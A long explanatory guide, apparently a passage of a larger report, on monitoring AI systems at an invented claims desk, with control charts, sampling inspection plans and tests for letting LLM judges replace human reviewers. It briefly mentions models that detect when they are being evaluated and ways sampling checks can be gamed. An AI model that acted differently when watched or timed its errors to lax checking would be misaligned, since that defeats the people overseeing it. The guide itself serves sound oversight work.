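| As usual | Fewer | Number of flags unchanged | New staff, new instructions or a habit of dismissing flags |
| As usual | More | Reviewers also uphold more sound seeded files, and overrides fall | Reviewers accepting flags unread |
| As usual | As usual | Case mix and override rate change | Different incoming cases |
| As usual | As usual | Audits find more missed errors | A new kind of error that the seeded cases don't cover |
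| Fewer | Fewer | Case mix unchanged | Harder seeded cases, or a change that affects both, such as a new form |

If reviewers accepted flags without reading them, the desk's detection rate would rise slightly, because they would uphold some correct flags that they now dismiss. The problem would show only in the override rate and the sound seeded files. These patterns suggest where to look first, but two causes can occur together, as when a storm changes the case mix and overloads the reviewers in the same week.

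A fault in the measuring instrument can also raise an alarm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers hospitals that use a model to judge another system's outputs and have clinicians audit a random sample. The paper proposes running a CUSUM on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge, but warns that a rise could come from the judge, the clinical system or a different mix of cases.

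Investigators also need records from before the alarm. Luis and colleagues lost the data behind two of their three kinds of monitoring at one site because the platform deleted it after 30 days. The desk's CUSUM takes about four weeks on average to detect a fall to 70%, so the same policy would often have deleted the records from the start of the decline before anyone could investigate.

### Graded responses

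At the NIST workshops, according to Rao and colleagues, one attendee said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists recalibration, a fallback system, auditing, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop thresholds in advance. A plan also needs a named owner and a deadline for each response, or an alarm can sit in a shared inbox while errors continue. For the claims desk, it might look like this:

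| Response | When | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any alarm | Check the data feed, recent changes and the seeded cases | Monitoring analyst | Two working days |
| Tighten review | Reviewers are missing more errors, or the cause is still unknown after two days | A second reviewer reads every dismissed file | Review manager | Next working day |
| Restrict use | The fault affects one kind of case | Reviewers decide those cases without the model | Head of claims | Same day |
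| Stop | The estimated detection rate is below 50%, or a fault is causing serious harm | Hold payments and go back to the previous model | Director on call | One hour |

The response should fit the cause. In the invented run, reviewers dismiss 22% of the real errors they see, or about 40 a week. If a second reviewer independently made the same proportion of mistakes, only about 9 a week would get past both. A second reviewer would not catch errors that the model had failed to flag. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining the model, a common reflex, as an option only after someone has found the root cause. Retraining would not have helped with the Mayo Clinic's mislabelled scans.

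Turning off a faulty model can do more harm than the fault. If the desk did so and paid every claim unchecked, all 200 weekly errors would get through, compared with 60 if the model stayed on and caught 70% of them. Having people read everything would catch about 150, but the desk has staff to read hundreds of files a week, not 10,000. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly argues that disabling an automated judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should verify the fallback before it releases the system. The desk should test the previous model on recent files before a fallback is needed, and work out how long it can hold payments.

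When a supplier provides the model, the contract needs to specify who is responsible for which monitoring tasks. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing these duties explicitly between provider and deployer. Van Acht's team argue that suppliers should provide monitoring tools, because building and maintaining them takes hospitals a lot of time. But a supplier can't see local staffing changes, such as a desk hiring three new reviewers.

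### Returning to normal

A week without an alarm after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the detection rate were still 70%, the p-chart would give no alarm in six weeks out of seven. The desk should require positive evidence of recovery before relaxing its precautions. For example, it could run 200 seeded errors through its normal process and relax the precautions only if it missed no more than 48. A system still at 70% would pass that test about 4% of the time, and one back at 80% would pass about 93% of the time. With 100 seeded errors and a limit of 22 misses, a system still at 70% would pass about 5% of the time, but one back at 80% would fail about a quarter of the time.

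The desk can also make the CUSUM more sensitive after a restart by starting it about halfway to the alarm limit, which *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calls a head start. If the repair has failed, starting at 5 instead of 0 cuts the average time to an alarm from 3.9 weeks to 2.4. If the repair has worked, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm before the CUSUM returns to zero.

When the new level is permanent, the desk has to recalculate its limits. For example, a better model that raises fewer false alarms will permanently lower the override rate, and the chart would then signal every week under the old limits. Recalculating after a decline is riskier, because if the desk accepts a detection rate of 77% as normal one year and 74% the next, no chart will signal the total loss. The desk should therefore also set a minimum detection rate that does not move with the baseline.

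## Rules for checking more or less by hand

When a model has performed well for months, an organisation will want to check less of its work. Factories faced the same decision with parts coming off a production line. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, proposed a rule for when a factory could switch from inspecting every part to inspecting a sample.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

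Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the plan in two steps:

1. Inspect every unit until *i* units in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the units. As soon as one of these is defective, go back to step 1.

Suppose the claims desk tries this on windscreen claims. The model calculates the payment on 2,000 claims a week, and a reviewer checks amounts before the money goes out. The desk sets *i* at 100 and *f* at 10%. If the model gets 1% of the amounts wrong, the reviewer has to check 173 claims on average to find 100 correct ones in a row. Sampling then lasts an average of 1,000 claims, because one claim in 100 is wrong and the reviewer checks one in ten. In a full cycle of 1,173 claims, the reviewer checks 273, or 23%: 173 before sampling starts and 100 during it.

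With *d* now standing for the defect rate, the general formula is:

average share inspected = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*)ⁱ)

If the reviewer corrects every error in the claims checked, the share of claims still wrong is *d* × (1 − share inspected).

| Wrong before checking | Share inspected | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
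| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

A worse model can leave fewer errors, because the reviewer then reads nearly everything. The last column peaks at about 1.09%, when the model gets 2.1% wrong. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit. An organisation can choose *i* and *f* to set a limit it can tolerate, without knowing the defect rate.

If the defect rate never changed, sampling would be a waste of money. Hryniewicz explains that with a constant rate and simple costs, the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing, depending on which side of a break-even rate the process falls:

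break-even defect rate = cost of a check ÷ (cost of an uncaught defect − cost of correcting a caught one)

If a check costs $3, an uncaught error $200 and a correction $50, checking breaks even at an error rate of 3 ÷ (200 − 50) = 2%. The table gives the average cost per claim.

| Policy | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Check everything | $3.50 | $5.50 |
| Dodge's plan | $2.35 | $5.73 |

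Dodge's plan is never the cheapest at a constant error rate, but with these costs it exceeds the better fixed policy by at most about 47 cents a claim. Choosing the wrong fixed policy costs $1.50 more at a 1% error rate and $4.50 more at 5%. The plan therefore limits the extra cost for a desk that doesn't know its error rate or expects it to change.

Hryniewicz considers the sudden return to full inspection the plan's weakest point, because a single defect can disrupt everyone's work. In a version that Dodge and Torrey published in 1951, full inspection returns only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. If "soon" means within the next 100 checks and the error rate is 1%, the desk would inspect 16% of claims instead of 23%, and 0.84% of claims would still be wrong instead of 0.77%. Another version lowers the inspection rate in steps, for example from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%. A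 US military standard also caps the length of full inspection. Once inspectors reach the cap, they stop until someone has dealt with the cause.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

A second family of rules applies to work grouped in lots, or batches. An inspector checks a sample from each lot, and the number of defects in the sample determines whether the whole lot passes. The US military standard MIL-STD-105 worked this way. Its last revision was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026) traces the current international standard back to MIL-STD-105.

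Both standards begin with normal inspection. Tightened inspection applies a stricter pass mark, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The table shows when inspectors must or may switch. Its ISO column combines SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* with an amendment, ISO (2011).

| Switch | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 lots rejected out of 5 or fewer in a row | Same |
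| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row accepted | Same |
| Normal to reduced | Last 10 lots accepted, few enough defects in their samples, steady production, and reduced inspection considered desirable | A "switching score" of at least 30 or, with approval, last 10 lots accepted, among other conditions |
| Reduced to normal | A lot rejected or only marginally accepted, production irregular or delayed, or another good reason | 1 lot rejected |
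| Tightened to stop | 5 lots rejected during tightened inspection | Same |

Two bad lots are enough to tighten inspection, but returning it to normal takes five good ones, and reducing it below normal usually takes about ten. Under the military standard, only a lot's first inspection counts towards tightening, so a desk could not protect its record by rerunning the model on a rejected batch. After a stop, inspection resumes at the tightened level, and only once someone has taken corrective action. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires someone to correct the cause before inspection goes from tightened back to normal. This is a sensible addition for an AI system, since five good weeks after an unexplained fault don't show that the fault has gone.

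The latest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a stage in which inspectors skip some randomly chosen lots once the producer and the product have qualified.

Suppose each week's 2,000 windscreen claims form a lot, and the reviewer checks 125 of them. The lot passes normal inspection with up to 3 errors and tightened inspection with up to 2. If 1% of amounts are wrong, 96% of lots pass normal inspection. If 3% are wrong, 48% pass normal inspection and 27% pass tightened. At that rate, tightening inspection would take about four weeks on average, and stopping it another seven. Daily lots would cut the total to about two weeks but require 625 checks a week. In either case, the desk has to hold every payment in a lot until the reviewer has checked the sample, which is practical for windscreen claims but not for decisions that people need at once.

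### Clusters of errors and model updates

Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as each unit having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. AI errors often violate both conditions. If the model misreads an invoice from a new garage, it will probably misread the next one from the same garage.

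Dodge's plan can work better when errors are clustered. Suppose 5,000 claims include a single run of 50 wrong ones, an error rate of 1%. If the run begins during sampling, about nine wrong payments go out before the reviewer finds one, and full inspection then catches the rest. This leaves 0.18% of claims wrong, compared with 0.77% when 50 errors are scattered at random.

This depends on the reviewer finishing each check before the next payment goes out. A production line delivers units one at a time, but a model can process 50 claims in seconds. If the desk paid all the unchecked claims before the reviewer checked the first sampled claim, it would make about 45 wrong payments instead of nine.

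A bad model update keeps causing errors. Each error has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so an average of nine get through before the reviewer finds one, whether the new error rate is 5% or 50%. There is about a one in twenty chance that 28 or more get through.

The desk can prevent this by returning to full inspection at every update, without waiting for an error. If the update is harmless and the error rate is still 1%, this adds about 156 checks. The ISO standard is meant for lots from one producer using one production process, and inspectors apply it separately to each process when there are several. A changed model is arguably a new process, so the old model's clean record shouldn't count towards it. The desk would also need notice of changes to the product around the model, because such changes caused the decline in Claude Code.

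### A reviewer who misses half the errors

The formulas above assume that the reviewer catches every error in the claims checked. The table shows the share of claims still wrong when the reviewer misses some.

| Wrong before checking | Reviewer catches all | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77% | 0.81% | 0.92% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.87% | 3.5% |

At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who misses half the errors lets through 14 times as many as one who catches them all. The missed errors get through and are also recorded as correct claims, so the reviewer reaches 100 claims in a row marked correct much sooner. As a result, the share of claims inspected falls from 95% to 58%.

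The desk's own records would hide the problem, because they would show errors in 2.5% of the claims checked. From this the desk would calculate that 1.04% of all payments were still wrong, just inside the limit of 1.09%. The real figure is 3.5%. There is no longer a useful limit, because if the model got 20% of amounts wrong, even full inspection would leave 10% wrong.

A reviewer who stops reading the claims will reach 100 clean ones in a row sooner than one who checks them, so the desk should seed the run with known errors and count the run only if the reviewer catches enough of them. With ten seeded errors and a pass mark of eight, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would pass about 93% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 5% of the time.

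False alarms cause the opposite problem. The desk's usual reviewers wrongly object to 10% of sound files. At that rate, even a perfect model would have about a one in 38,000 chance of passing 100 checks without an objection, so the desk would almost never leave full inspection. A second person therefore has to confirm each error before it resets the count.

### People who adapt to the plan

Without statistical control, Dodge's limit of 1.09% no longer applies, although Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that there is still a limit. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

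worst-case share of defects remaining = (1/*f* − 1) ÷ (1/*f* + *i*)

With the desk's settings this is 9 ÷ 110, or 8.2%. A garage could produce this rate if it submitted all the windscreen claims and always knew whether the desk was sampling. It would send 100 honest claims to end full inspection, then only inflated ones. On average, the reviewer would catch the tenth inflated claim, after nine had gone through, and the cycle would start again.

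No real garage has that much control, and Hryniewicz notes that critics find the worst case hardly realistic. But a garage whose claims were being paid faster might guess that sampling had begun. The desk can make exploiting that guess less profitable by requiring a longer clean record. If *i* were 1,000, the worst case would be 0.9%. The desk should also choose claims at random instead of checking every tenth one, and choose them only after the model has produced its answer, which matters with models that can detect when someone is evaluating them.

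Australia uses this kind of plan at its border, where the rules are public. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, importers of certain foods and other products qualify for fewer checks after passing a set number in a row. If the reduced rate is 20%, each line of goods in a consignment has a 20% chance of being checked, and a failure returns the importer to a rate of 100%. The department sets the required number of passes and the reduced rate according to the risk of each type of import, and reviews them regularly. In August 2026, the department's *New plant commodities incorporated onto the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* (2026) announced the addition of garlic, pomegranate seeds and bulgur wheat.

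It can also help when the people being inspected adapt to the plan. Rossiter and Hester, in *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives*, model the border scheme as a game in which importers decide how much to spend on keeping pests out of their goods. They conclude that such schemes suit goods where a cheap one-off investment reduces the risk, and where being inspected or failing an inspection is expensive. Importers then have a good reason to send cleaner goods.

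That incentive is also built into the lot-based standards. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) describes their purpose as putting economic and psychological pressure on a supplier to maintain quality. A model can't respond to that pressure. Its supplier might, but only if the contract makes rejected batches expensive for the supplier. Inside the claims desk, the incentives may even be perverse, because a clean record means less work for the reviewers and lower costs for their manager.

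### When there are too few reviewers

Dodge's plan requires enough staff for weeks when the model's error rate is high. Suppose the reviewers have time to check 600 windscreen claims a week. If the model gets 1% wrong, the plan requires about 466 checks, which they can manage. It requires more than 600 once the error rate passes about 1.3%, and about 1,900 at 5%. If the desk made only 600 checks at that rate and paid the other 1,400 claims without checking them, it would make 70 wrong payments a week, or 3.5% of all claims. The desk needs to decide in advance what to do when reviewers can't keep up, such as holding payments or going back to an earlier model.

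Growth in the number of claims can use up the same capacity even if the model gets no worse. At 20,000 claims a week and a 1% error rate, the plan would require about 4,700 checks a week. Cutting *f* to 1% would reduce this to 537, but the reviewers would then catch less than 3% of the errors. After a bad update, an average of 99 errors would get through before one appeared in the sample, and the reviewers could not then read all 20,000 claims.

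At that volume, checking by hand can still measure the error rate but hardly reduces it. As with audit samples, the number of checks needed to measure it barely depends on volume, so a few hundred a week may be enough. The desk would then need a method other than human review to stop the errors the sample reveals.

### Small frequent harms and large rare ones

Dodge's formulas count every defect equally, but the military standard divides defects into critical, major and minor. A critical defect is one likely to make a product unsafe or to stop something like a ship or an aircraft from doing its job. Inspectors apply the switching rules to each class separately, so a good record on minor defects doesn't lead to fewer checks for major ones.

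Even separate classes don't solve the problem of very rare errors. Suppose the desk also settles 100 injury claims a week, and the model gets one in 2,000 badly wrong, with each error costing $200,000. With the same settings as before, Dodge's plan would have reviewers check about 10% of these claims, so roughly nine in ten of the errors would get through. Each unchecked claim loses $100 on average. A review that costs $20 and catches 90% of the errors saves an average of $90, so people should review every injury claim.

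A long clean record would not change this. Review stops being worthwhile only when the error rate falls to about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, the desk would need about 30,000 claims without an error, which would take nearly six years. By then it would probably have replaced the model several times. The Department of Defense considers its plans unsuitable where defect rates are measured in parts per million.

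The desk can therefore sort its decisions by volume and by the cost of an error. The figures for letters are also invented.

| Decision | Number per week | Cost of an error | Checking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of routine letters | 10,000 | $3 | Check a fixed random sample to measure the error rate |
| Windscreen payments | 2,000 | $200 | Dodge's plan, with full inspection after every update |
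| Files flagged for serious errors | 670 | $200 or $2,000 | A person reads every file |
| Injury settlements | 100 | $200,000 | A person always decides, and a specialist checks the largest |

The flagged files would stay under full inspection even under Dodge's plan. Only 27% of the flags are right, so reviewers would never see 100 correct ones in a row. If the model improved enough, those files could move to sampling, but injury settlements should stay under full inspection whatever the model's record. Australia's border scheme makes similar exceptions, since the department can still require checks on every consignment where it has particular biosecurity concerns.

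For small, frequent harms, the total matters more than any single case. A $3 mistake repeated in every letter would cost $30,000 a week, so the desk should track the error rate on a control chart and be able to withdraw a template quickly. Serious errors in injury settlements would occur only about once every 20 weeks, too rarely for a chart to be much use. For these errors, the desk learns more by investigating each one that a reviewer catches, including how close it came to getting through.

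## When an automated check may replace a human one

When a desk makes far more decisions than its reviewers can read, a second model can check every decision, as a classifier does for commands in Claude Code. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge, and call the people whose labels it might replace annotators.

The evidence needed before an automated judge replaces a human one depends on the judge's job. If it only measures an error rate, it can be fairly inaccurate, as long as someone knows how inaccurate it is. If it has to stop individual errors, it must do about as well as the person it replaces, including on the rare bad cases.

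### Why raw agreement is not enough

The case for using language models as judges often starts with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which tested how well they compare answers to open-ended questions. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) summarises the result: GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

Agreement, like plain accuracy, means little when errors are rare. If 2% of files are bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect auditor 98% of the time. This judge would score 0 on Cohen's kappa.

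A manager still can't tell from kappa what score is high enough. Competent people disagree, so even a good annotator would score below 100% against the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual people.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test has four steps:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 cases.
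2. The analyst leaves out one person and compares that person's labels and the model's with everyone else's. This gives the share of cases on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. The model wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is.
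4. The analyst repeats this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats, and the model passes if it is at least 50%.

Suppose three of the claims desk's auditors and a judge label 100 files.

| Auditor left out | Judge at least as good | Auditor at least as good | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 92% | Judge wins | No win |
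| B | 90% | 88% | Judge wins | Judge wins |
| C | 80% | 95% | No win | No win |
| **Winning rate** | | | 67% (pass) | 33% (fail) |

The test statistic is the auditor's share minus the judge's share minus the margin ε, all divided by the standard error. For auditor A, with a margin of 0.2, it is (0.92 − 0.88 − 0.2) ÷ 0.045 = −3.6, which is clearly significant. With a margin of 0.1, it is only −1.3.

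The choice of margin can decide the result. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every model failed with margins below 0.05 and almost every one passed with margins above 0.3. They suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. A larger margin for replacing experts makes sense when labelling research data. For a safety check, the desk should also consider the harm a missed error could cause, which may justify a much smaller margin.

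They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With simple prompts, GPT-4o passed on six of the datasets. None of the models passed on a sample from MT-Bench, one of the sources behind the 80% figure. Results also varied within a task. When describing images of skin lesions, all the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A desk should therefore test a judge separately on each thing it will check.

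The basic test has a serious flaw when one label is very common. In a dataset of summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A weak model that also gave mostly top scores passed on consistency, while stronger models that used the whole scale did worse.

At the claims desk, a judge that approved everything would pass. In a sample of 100 files with two errors, it would match careful auditors on 98 files and do worse on two, well within either margin. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that the two bad files count as much as the 98 sound ones. The judge then fails, but the weighted sample carries only as much information as about eight equally weighted files. It would be better for the desk to add bad files that auditors have already confirmed, until the sample has about 50 of each kind.

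### AltRA-Test: no shared annotators

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same cases. This is often impractical, for example when each reviewer on a large team handles only a few files. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each case still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from different people for each case.

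The test draws a random set of cases, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for more than two people. The test repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, agreement in the mixed panel is higher than human agreement minus a margin:

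margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the model has to keep agreement above 0.56. This formula is for panels of three. The margin is smaller for larger panels because replacing one label has less effect.

Omar and colleagues ran the test in simulations where they knew the right answers, so they could check whether it accepted the right models. With 100 cases, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people, and with 200 cases it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. When the labels were yes-or-no, it accepted only 82% of the better models even with 200 cases, so a desk that wants a model to approve or reject files should plan for more than 200 cases.

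Because the test corrects for chance, it is much harder to pass by always giving the same answer. A simulated model that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was close to zero, and then in at most 32% of runs. Random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

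A further experiment covered 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt, and in 47% when each model used the prompt that suited it best. The 47% is probably too high, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four of the other datasets.

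On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

On datasets where both tests could run, they agreed in only 68 of 94 cases. On an irony dataset, AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the older test accepted none. There were no correct answers to show which test was right, so a pass on one test is weaker evidence than it seems.

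A model can also pass overall while disagreeing with one group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed.

### Correcting a judge's error rate

A judge that fails these tests can still measure an error rate if the desk knows how often it is wrong. Suppose a judge reads the desk's 10,000 routine letters a week and reports that 10% are faulty. Earlier checks showed that it detects 80% of faulty letters and clears 95% of sound ones, so its false alarm rate is 5%. The corrected rate is:

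true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%

The counts confirm this. If 667 of 10,000 letters are faulty, the judge catches 533 of them and wrongly flags 467 of the 9,333 sound ones, for a total of 1,000 flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for accuracy, with a confidence interval.

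The interval matters because the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. A false alarm rate of 3% would give a corrected rate of 9.1%, while 7% would give 4.1%. To estimate the false alarm rate to within two percentage points, the desk would need people to check about 460 sound letters. The problem is worse with a weak judge. If it detected 60% of faulty letters and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would produce an error of five points in the corrected rate.

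The desk can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that most of the older models it tested leaned towards calling answers correct. By contrast, the most susceptible overseer in Chen and colleagues' experiment rejected most of the correct recommendations.

Comparing two models is riskier still, because a judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) highlights this problem. Suppose a second letter-writing model also gets 6.7% of its letters wrong, but the judge detects only 60% of the faulty ones. The judge would flag 8.7% of the model's letters as faulty. If the desk assumed a detection rate of 80%, it would correct this to 4.9% and wrongly conclude that the second model was better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method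 that lets the judge's error rates vary between kinds of output.

Correction also can't identify the faulty letters. The judge still misses 133 of them, and 467 of its 1,000 flags are still wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above relies on error rates measured in the past. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead measures the judge's bias on current cases. Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method, described earlier, is a version of it. It uses human labels on a small random sample to correct the judge's overall figure.

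Suppose the judge flags 10% of this week's letters. In a random sample of 500, people find 30 faulty letters (6%), while the judge flags 45 (9%). The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimated share of this week's letters that are faulty is 10% − 3% = 7%.

For this judge, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, no better than with the 500 human labels alone. Giving the judge's figures a weight of about one half lowers the standard error to 0.9 points, which would take about 800 human labels to achieve without the judge.

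A judge that detected 99% of faulty letters and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of sound ones would save far more labelling, because the same 500 labels would be as informative as nearly 4,000 without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when an automated judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, using the judge cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

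Suppose, for example, that a model gets 200 of 10,000 letters wrong. A judge that is no more accurate would also make at least 200 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind would flag all 200 faulty letters and 200 sound ones. Half of its flags would be wrong, and people would still have to find out which. Its labels would remove about half of the statistical uncertainty, as much as doubling the human sample would.

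The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. It doesn't apply when a strong model checks a weaker one. It also applies only to estimating a rate, so it doesn't limit how many individual errors a judge can catch.

### Cascades: answering only when confident

An automated judge may be good enough to decide the easy cases even if it can't be trusted with all of them. In a cascade, a cheap judge answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2024) shows how to set the threshold so that the judge's answers agree with people's at a chosen rate. The method measures confidence by having the judge imitate several annotators and checking how often the imitations agree.

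Suppose the desk wants the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the files it decides. People first label 500 files. The desk starts with a strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it calculates the highest disagreement rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence.

| Confidence threshold | Files the judge decides | Disagreements | Upper limit on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
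| 0.9 | 200 | 8 (4.0%) | 7% |
| 0.8 | 320 | 21 (6.6%) | 9% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 34 (8.5%) | 11% |

The desk stops at 0.8, the last threshold with an upper limit on disagreement below 10%. The judge then decides 64% of files and passes on the other 36%. At 0.7, the observed disagreement is also below 10%, but the true rate might not be. Because the desk stops at the first failure, trying several thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee.

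The guarantee holds only if new files come from the same source as the 500. There is also up to a 5% chance that the 500 files were unusually easy and the threshold is too low. The guarantee covers only the average over all the files the judge decides, so the judge could still be wrong about most boat claims if there are few of them.

If 2% of files are bad, a judge that confidently approves every file still meets a guarantee of 90% agreement. The desk should therefore set a separate limit on the share of bad files that the judge approves. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 10%, the desk would need to test the judge on at least 29 bad files and find that it approves none of them. A random sample would need about 1,450 files to contain that many bad ones, so it takes less work to use errors that auditors have already confirmed.

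### Shared blind spots

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. The claims model misses 20 of the 200 serious errors each week. Suppose the desk adds a judge that also misses 20. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the judge catches about 18 of the model's 20. If both systems read a certain form badly and share 15 misses, the judge catches only five. Its overall detection rate is 90% either way, so the desk has to test the judge on errors the model missed.

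Judges may also favour outputs from their own family of models. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed the Alternative Annotator Test with a winning rate of 0.67, but warns that either could be biased in this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one model family for all its agents and judges, and acknowledges that it can't separate the faults of judges in general from those of that family. The Penda study had a similar weakness, since GPT-4.1 graded notes that clinicians had revised with help from GPT-4o.

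Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives only 91%. The paper also found that stronger judges were less biased but still inconsistent. One of them changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers it was comparing.

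A check that works differently from the model is often more valuable than another similar judge. For example, a persuasive explanation has no effect on a program that recalculates a payment from the invoice total. People also miss different errors than models do. But as Omar and colleagues acknowledge, a test that uses human labels as the standard can't detect errors that people and the judge share.

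Repeated tuning can create blind spots that weren't there at first. If developers keep adjusting a model until the automated judge passes its outputs, they will also select for mistakes the judge misses.

### Updates to the model or the judge

Evidence about a judge applies only to the versions of the judge and the model that were tested. Suppose an update raises the letter judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 8%, while the letters stay the same. The judge's reported failure rate would be 12.8%, which the old correction would adjust to 10.4%. The desk would think its letters had become much worse.

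An update to the model can be just as disruptive, because the new version's mistakes may be harder to detect. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this as future-proofing, meaning whether a judge trained on older models' answers can still assess newer ones.

Changing what the judge sees can alter its error rates. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, judges checked a recommendation against customer reviews. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced wrongful rejections, although the reviews were the same. The amount of detail in the accompanying account barely affected the two strongest models, but three open-weight models became more likely to reject a recommendation as the account grew longer.

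The desk should keep the automated judge's version and instructions fixed, and rerun a set of files with known answers whenever either one changes. After an update to the claims model, people need to label a fresh sample before the desk relies on the judge's approvals again, because the only mistakes in the old files are the old model's.

### When the human labels are wrong

Annotators' mistakes can make a good judge look bad. Half the errors reported by the auditor in the first section were false. If the desk tested a perfect judge against those reports, the judge would flag only the real errors, so its detection rate would appear to be 50%.

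Careless annotators can also make a poor judge look good in the Alternative Annotator Test, because a model can more easily beat people who are often wrong. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how well the annotators agree, and use a smaller margin and more cases when agreement is low.

Adjudicating the disagreements would show that the perfect judge in the example was right, as long as the adjudicator doesn't know which answer came from the judge. But adjudication can't find errors that the judge and the auditor both missed. To find those, the desk needs cases whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as seeded errors or claims that later proved fraudulent.

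Using another model to produce the reference labels saves money but brings back the problem of shared blind spots. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this "a real weakness".

### The case for a permanent human sample

Every method in this section depends on recent human labels, so an organisation that stops collecting them will eventually be unable to tell whether its judge works. Labels from the cases that a cascade sends to people aren't enough, because they don't show how well the judge does on the cases it decides confidently. The organisation therefore needs a permanent random sample of cases, labelled by people who haven't yet seen the judge's answer.

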